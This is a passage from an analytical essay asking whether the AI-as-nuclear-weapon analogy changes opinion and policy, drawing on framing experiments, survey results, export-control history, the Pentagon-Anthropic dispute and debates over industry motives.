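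Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, attributed the null result to the classification of one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. In 2011 people had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, but a new group in 2014 placed it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified it as reform and combined the relevant data from Steen's largest experiment with data from a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of "virus" readers. Under the old classification, "virus" readers had chosen enforcement more often.

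Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is risky, because researchers can often find a classification that makes the results fit their theory. The ratings were at least a separate check. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner experiment in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better schools. Patrols were the choice of 61.0% of "beast" readers and 53.4% of "virus" readers.

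That difference of 7.6 percentage points is less than half the original 18, and about a third of the gap between Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment. Even this smaller figure is uncertain. By the usual formula, the number of readers each version needs for a four-in-five chance of detecting such a difference is:

7.84 × (0.61 × 0.39 + 0.534 × 0.466) ÷ 0.076² ≈ 660

The experiment had about 260 participants per version. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true difference may well be smaller.

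Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported replicating the effect with 115 German speakers. However, they tested only for a difference in the expected direction and left out answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they included those answers, as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant. Together, the crime experiments suggest that a metaphor can slightly influence policy preferences under favourable conditions, and that a person's politics matter more.

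### What experiments on AI have found

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults and included an experiment on messages about an AI arms race with China. They told everyone that, according to leading analysts, such a race was beginning. Some people read nothing more, while others read one of three short articles: a nationalist call to stay ahead of China, a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal to use AI for the good of all humanity. Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages.

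According to GovAI's *Executive summary*, Americans gave mixed support to both policies, and information about the risks of a race slightly reduced support for military investment. The nationalist article and the appeal to humanity had no clear effect. This is some evidence that an argument about consequences is more persuasive than a patriotic slogan. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the phrase "arms race", because even the people who read no article had just heard that an arms race was beginning.

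Many people in the experiment also saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, concludes that anyone who warns of an arms race has to explain the trade-offs between policies. A speaker who says only that AI is dangerous may persuade an audience and still leave it supporting both a treaty and a bigger military budget.

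*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment on autonomous weapons that found a larger effect. Support was 61% when the researchers presented the weapons as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41% when they presented them as offensive and no more effective. But the two descriptions gave the weapons different uses and benefits, so people had good reason to answer differently.

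*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant recent experiment. Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans read several pages of news articles and similar material about AI. Each of four groups read about either chatbots or recommendation systems, in wording that either did or did not make the systems sound human. For example, one group read that nobody understands how the models "think", while another read about the "mechanisms" behind them. The wording made little or no difference to views on who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers, or whether safety tests are effective.

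A fifth group, of 97 people, read a "Doomsday" packet of articles on catastrophic risks, which included a warning that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their views on responsibility and jobs barely changed, and the result on loss of human control was inconclusive. The nuclear comparison was one sentence among several pages of alarming material, so its contribution is unknown. Hou and colleagues think the substance of a text probably matters more than its style, though they acknowledge that small effects could build up over years.

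*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) found a clearer effect of labels, but on users rather than policy. Participants planned a trip with what they thought was an AI assistant but was secretly a person. Beforehand, most of them saw a metaphor that suggested how warm and how competent the assistant would be. They rated the assistant more highly when the metaphor suggested less competence. If that applies more widely, some people may be disappointed with chatbots that the US government calls "super intelligence".

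Fear of AI does not necessarily make people want less of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026 and found that those who saw AI as risky tended to be more supportive of military AI. This is only a correlation, and people who see the world as dangerous may both fear AI and favour strong armies. Still, it is a reason to doubt that calling AI a superweapon will lead governments to stop building it.

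People's attitudes can also influence the words they choose. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors people use for AI, on the theory that these reveal what they already feel. A voter who calls AI a thief may have worried about losing a job before ever using the word. Counting how often opponents of AI use frightening words therefore cannot show that the words made them opponents.

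Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests the word "superweapon", or that tests the nuclear comparison separately from the rest of a message. Researchers could easily run one by giving everyone the same page of facts about frontier models, changing only whether the first sentence calls AI a superweapon, a strategic asset or a technology, and then asking about export controls, a treaty and state ownership. They would need about 2,000 people to detect an effect as small as the one in the last crime experiment. Congressional staff would be better subjects than the public, but it would be hard to find enough who were willing.

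### One comparison, many policies

A speaker's use of the nuclear analogy is a poor guide to which policy they will support, whether or not the analogy can change opinions. Hatz adds an AI research organisation modelled on CERN, the European laboratory for nuclear and particle physics, to the proposals that cite nuclear precedents. Her review also mentions that the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles draw on other models, such as product safety law and responsible innovation.

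| Policy | Who has proposed it | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|
| International agency or treaty | Altman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023 | IAEA inspections |
| National crash programme | The U.S.-China Commission, 2024 | The Manhattan Project |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Mutual assured destruction |
| Export controls | Amodei, 2026 | Not arming North Korea |
| State control of AI companies | Ben Thompson, 2026 | The ban on private nuclear weapons |
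| Shared research laboratory | Supporters of a "CERN for AI" | CERN |

Several of these policies conflict. For example, a country cannot easily run a secret crash programme and also share its results with an international laboratory. Amodei used one remark to argue against selling chips, and Thompson used the same remark to argue against Amodei's independence. If comparing AI to nuclear weapons were enough to cause a policy, the people who make the comparison should agree far more than they do. Something else must determine which part of nuclear history each of them picks, most likely their jobs, their politics and their existing beliefs about China or AI.

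Listeners differ as much as speakers do. Gruber quotes the technology journalist Nilay Patel as calling Thompson's column "a full-throated case for fascism", but Gruber himself read the same passage as a case against rule by corporations. Both were responding to the same analogy, so it cannot explain their disagreement.

The analogy might still persuade people that the state must do something, even if it leaves open what. Every policy in the table gives governments a larger role than they would have with ordinary software, and people who want AI left to the market, such as Huang, tend to reject the comparison. But people who already want a larger role for the state could just as easily be adopting the comparison because it helps their case.

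A government can decide to regulate AI without comparing it to nuclear weapons, as the European Union did. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before that comparison reached a wide public, and treated AI more like lifts or medical devices. Legislators later added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, after warnings about catastrophic risk had become common. Those warnings may have influenced the additions, but legislators also had another reason to make them. Without them, the law would have barely covered ChatGPT, which had since become the best-known AI product in the world.

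### What came before each decision

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT was released and almost eight months before the statement that put AI alongside nuclear war, so neither can have prompted them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained that September that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The government was worried about Chinese supercomputers and weapons programmes, including nuclear ones, and it could justify the controls on those grounds without believing that AI itself was like a bomb.

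Later changes to the controls don't follow the analogy either. Amodei made his comparison with North Korea in January 2026, and the government went on licensing H200s. It tightened the rules on rented chips that November, after the Megaspeed scandal, a case of suspected diversion, had drawn attention to them. Amodei's comparison had less visible effect than the scandal, though it may have encouraged members of Congress who were already pressing for tougher rules.

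The U.S.-China Commission used the Manhattan Project comparison a year before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which also invoked the project. On Khong's theory, an analogy should help explain which option leaders choose, but this one fitted both the Commission's call for a race and Trump's science platform. Money and institutions seem to explain more of the choice. The Department of Energy already had the laboratories and supercomputers, so it could build a platform without waiting for Congress to pay for a crash programme.

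Talk of a race with China is more likely to have influenced the testing order of June 2026. Trump cited America's lead over China when he made the decision, and that explanation fits the direction of the change. The industry also wanted a shorter review, which could explain the change instead. But both may have mattered, since a president may listen to lobbyists more readily when they appeal to something he already cares about.

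The Pentagon's action against Anthropic is the hardest case for the view that the nuclear analogy drives policy. Amodei made his Davos remark a month before Hegseth's ultimatum, so it could have played a part. But the Pentagon had already demanded "all lawful uses" the previous autumn, and in his memo Emil Michael worried about an unreliable supplier. Ben Thompson published his nuclear argument only after Hegseth had announced the punishment. The outside brief that cited Anthropic's own warnings about AI came later still, when the government's allies were defending the decision in court.

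Siegler believes the nuclear comparison was fuelling the debate, but he also offers a simpler explanation, that the administration and Anthropic's leaders just don't like each other. He points to how quickly the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. He also notes that the dispute came to a head while the United States was preparing to attack Iran, and suggests that the Pentagon may have wanted the terms settled first. Dislike explains why the administration punished Anthropic and didn't just cancel its contract. The coming war helps explain the deadline, and the belief that elected leaders should command the military explains why officials objected to the limits at all.

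None of these explanations depends on comparing AI to a superweapon, so the analogy probably served more to justify the Pentagon's action afterwards than to cause it. Private messages from before 24 February in which officials compared Claude to a bomb would be a good reason to change that judgement. The analogy may still have mattered as a justification, because it gave people who disliked the punishment a reason to accept that some confrontation between the state and AI companies was inevitable. That may make it easier for the next administration to act.

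The official change from "AI" to "super intelligence" is a rare chance to see whether a new term affects policy, and it has not produced an obvious change of direction. In the weeks after the order, the government continued earlier policies by signing a voluntary accord with companies, tightening chip rules and talking to China. Changes in vocabulary may take years to have an effect, though, and by then too much else will have happened for anyone to isolate it.

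### Fear, calm and money

Critics have long accused AI companies of frightening people to get attention and investment. The Center for Data Innovation complained that OpenAI made headlines by claiming to have built an algorithm that was "too dangerous to release". This was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in full that November. It seems harmless now, so OpenAI was probably too worried. But a company that is unsure what a new product can do may sensibly release it in stages, and the headlines alone do not show that OpenAI was only pretending to be worried.

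Another version of the charge is that fear helps large companies keep out competitors. Making Science Public (2024) reproduces the complaint that "nuke-inspired regulation" would protect tech companies without stopping anyone from building powerful AI. Licensing does tend to favour firms that can afford lawyers and safety teams. That is a reason to exempt small developers from expensive rules, whether or not the danger is real.

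Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations compare AI to nuclear technology when describing its risks, but use a supposed arms race to escape the safety standards that nuclear engineers developed. Their argument suggests a way to test whether the comparison is sincere, which is to see whether the people who make it accept those standards. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, proposed that nuclear plants should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that technologists in a democracy should measure such risks and let others decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now do both themselves.

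A company that truly believes it is building something like a nuclear weapon should accept comparably strict rules, so the accusation is fair against any company that lobbies to avoid them. It is less fair as a general account of the industry, since Altman publicly suggested a licensing body for AI in 2023. Starr's method also requires estimating how often a system will fail, which nobody can yet do with much confidence for a frontier model. A developer can fail in good faith to meet a standard it does not know how to apply, though that is also a reason not to deploy the model in a weapon.

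The counter-charge is that chip sellers and investors play down the danger because they profit when people are calm about AI. Huang called the nuclear comparison "lunacy" while running a company that could sell China billions of dollars' worth of chips. Marc Andreessen, who accused regulation's supporters of hypocrisy, invests in AI companies that regulation might slow down. In 2025 his firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a political fund of more than $100 million that favours light regulation. Anthropic, whose head warns about AI more than most, gave $20 million to a group on the other side in 2026. Brockman's backing of the fund is also some evidence against the claim that AI companies want strict rules to keep out competitors.

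Most of these people may mean what they say. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, almost five years before Anthropic existed, and his company lost its Pentagon business because it refused to give up its limits. The chip controls he calls for also hurt Chinese competitors, but they fit what he has said for years. Huang spent decades selling graphics chips to gamers and scientists before anyone compared them to uranium, so he probably sees them as ordinary products.

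People can also reach either view without a financial stake in a company like Nvidia or Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI is a normal technology, are academics. Researchers do still have reputations to protect, and they can make money from an alarming or reassuring book.

Self-interest can influence a debate without anyone lying. People who think AI is extremely dangerous may join a company that promises to be careful, while people who think it is ordinary software are more comfortable at one that sells it to everyone. Each company then hires more people who think the same way, and its employees' sincere beliefs come to match its business.
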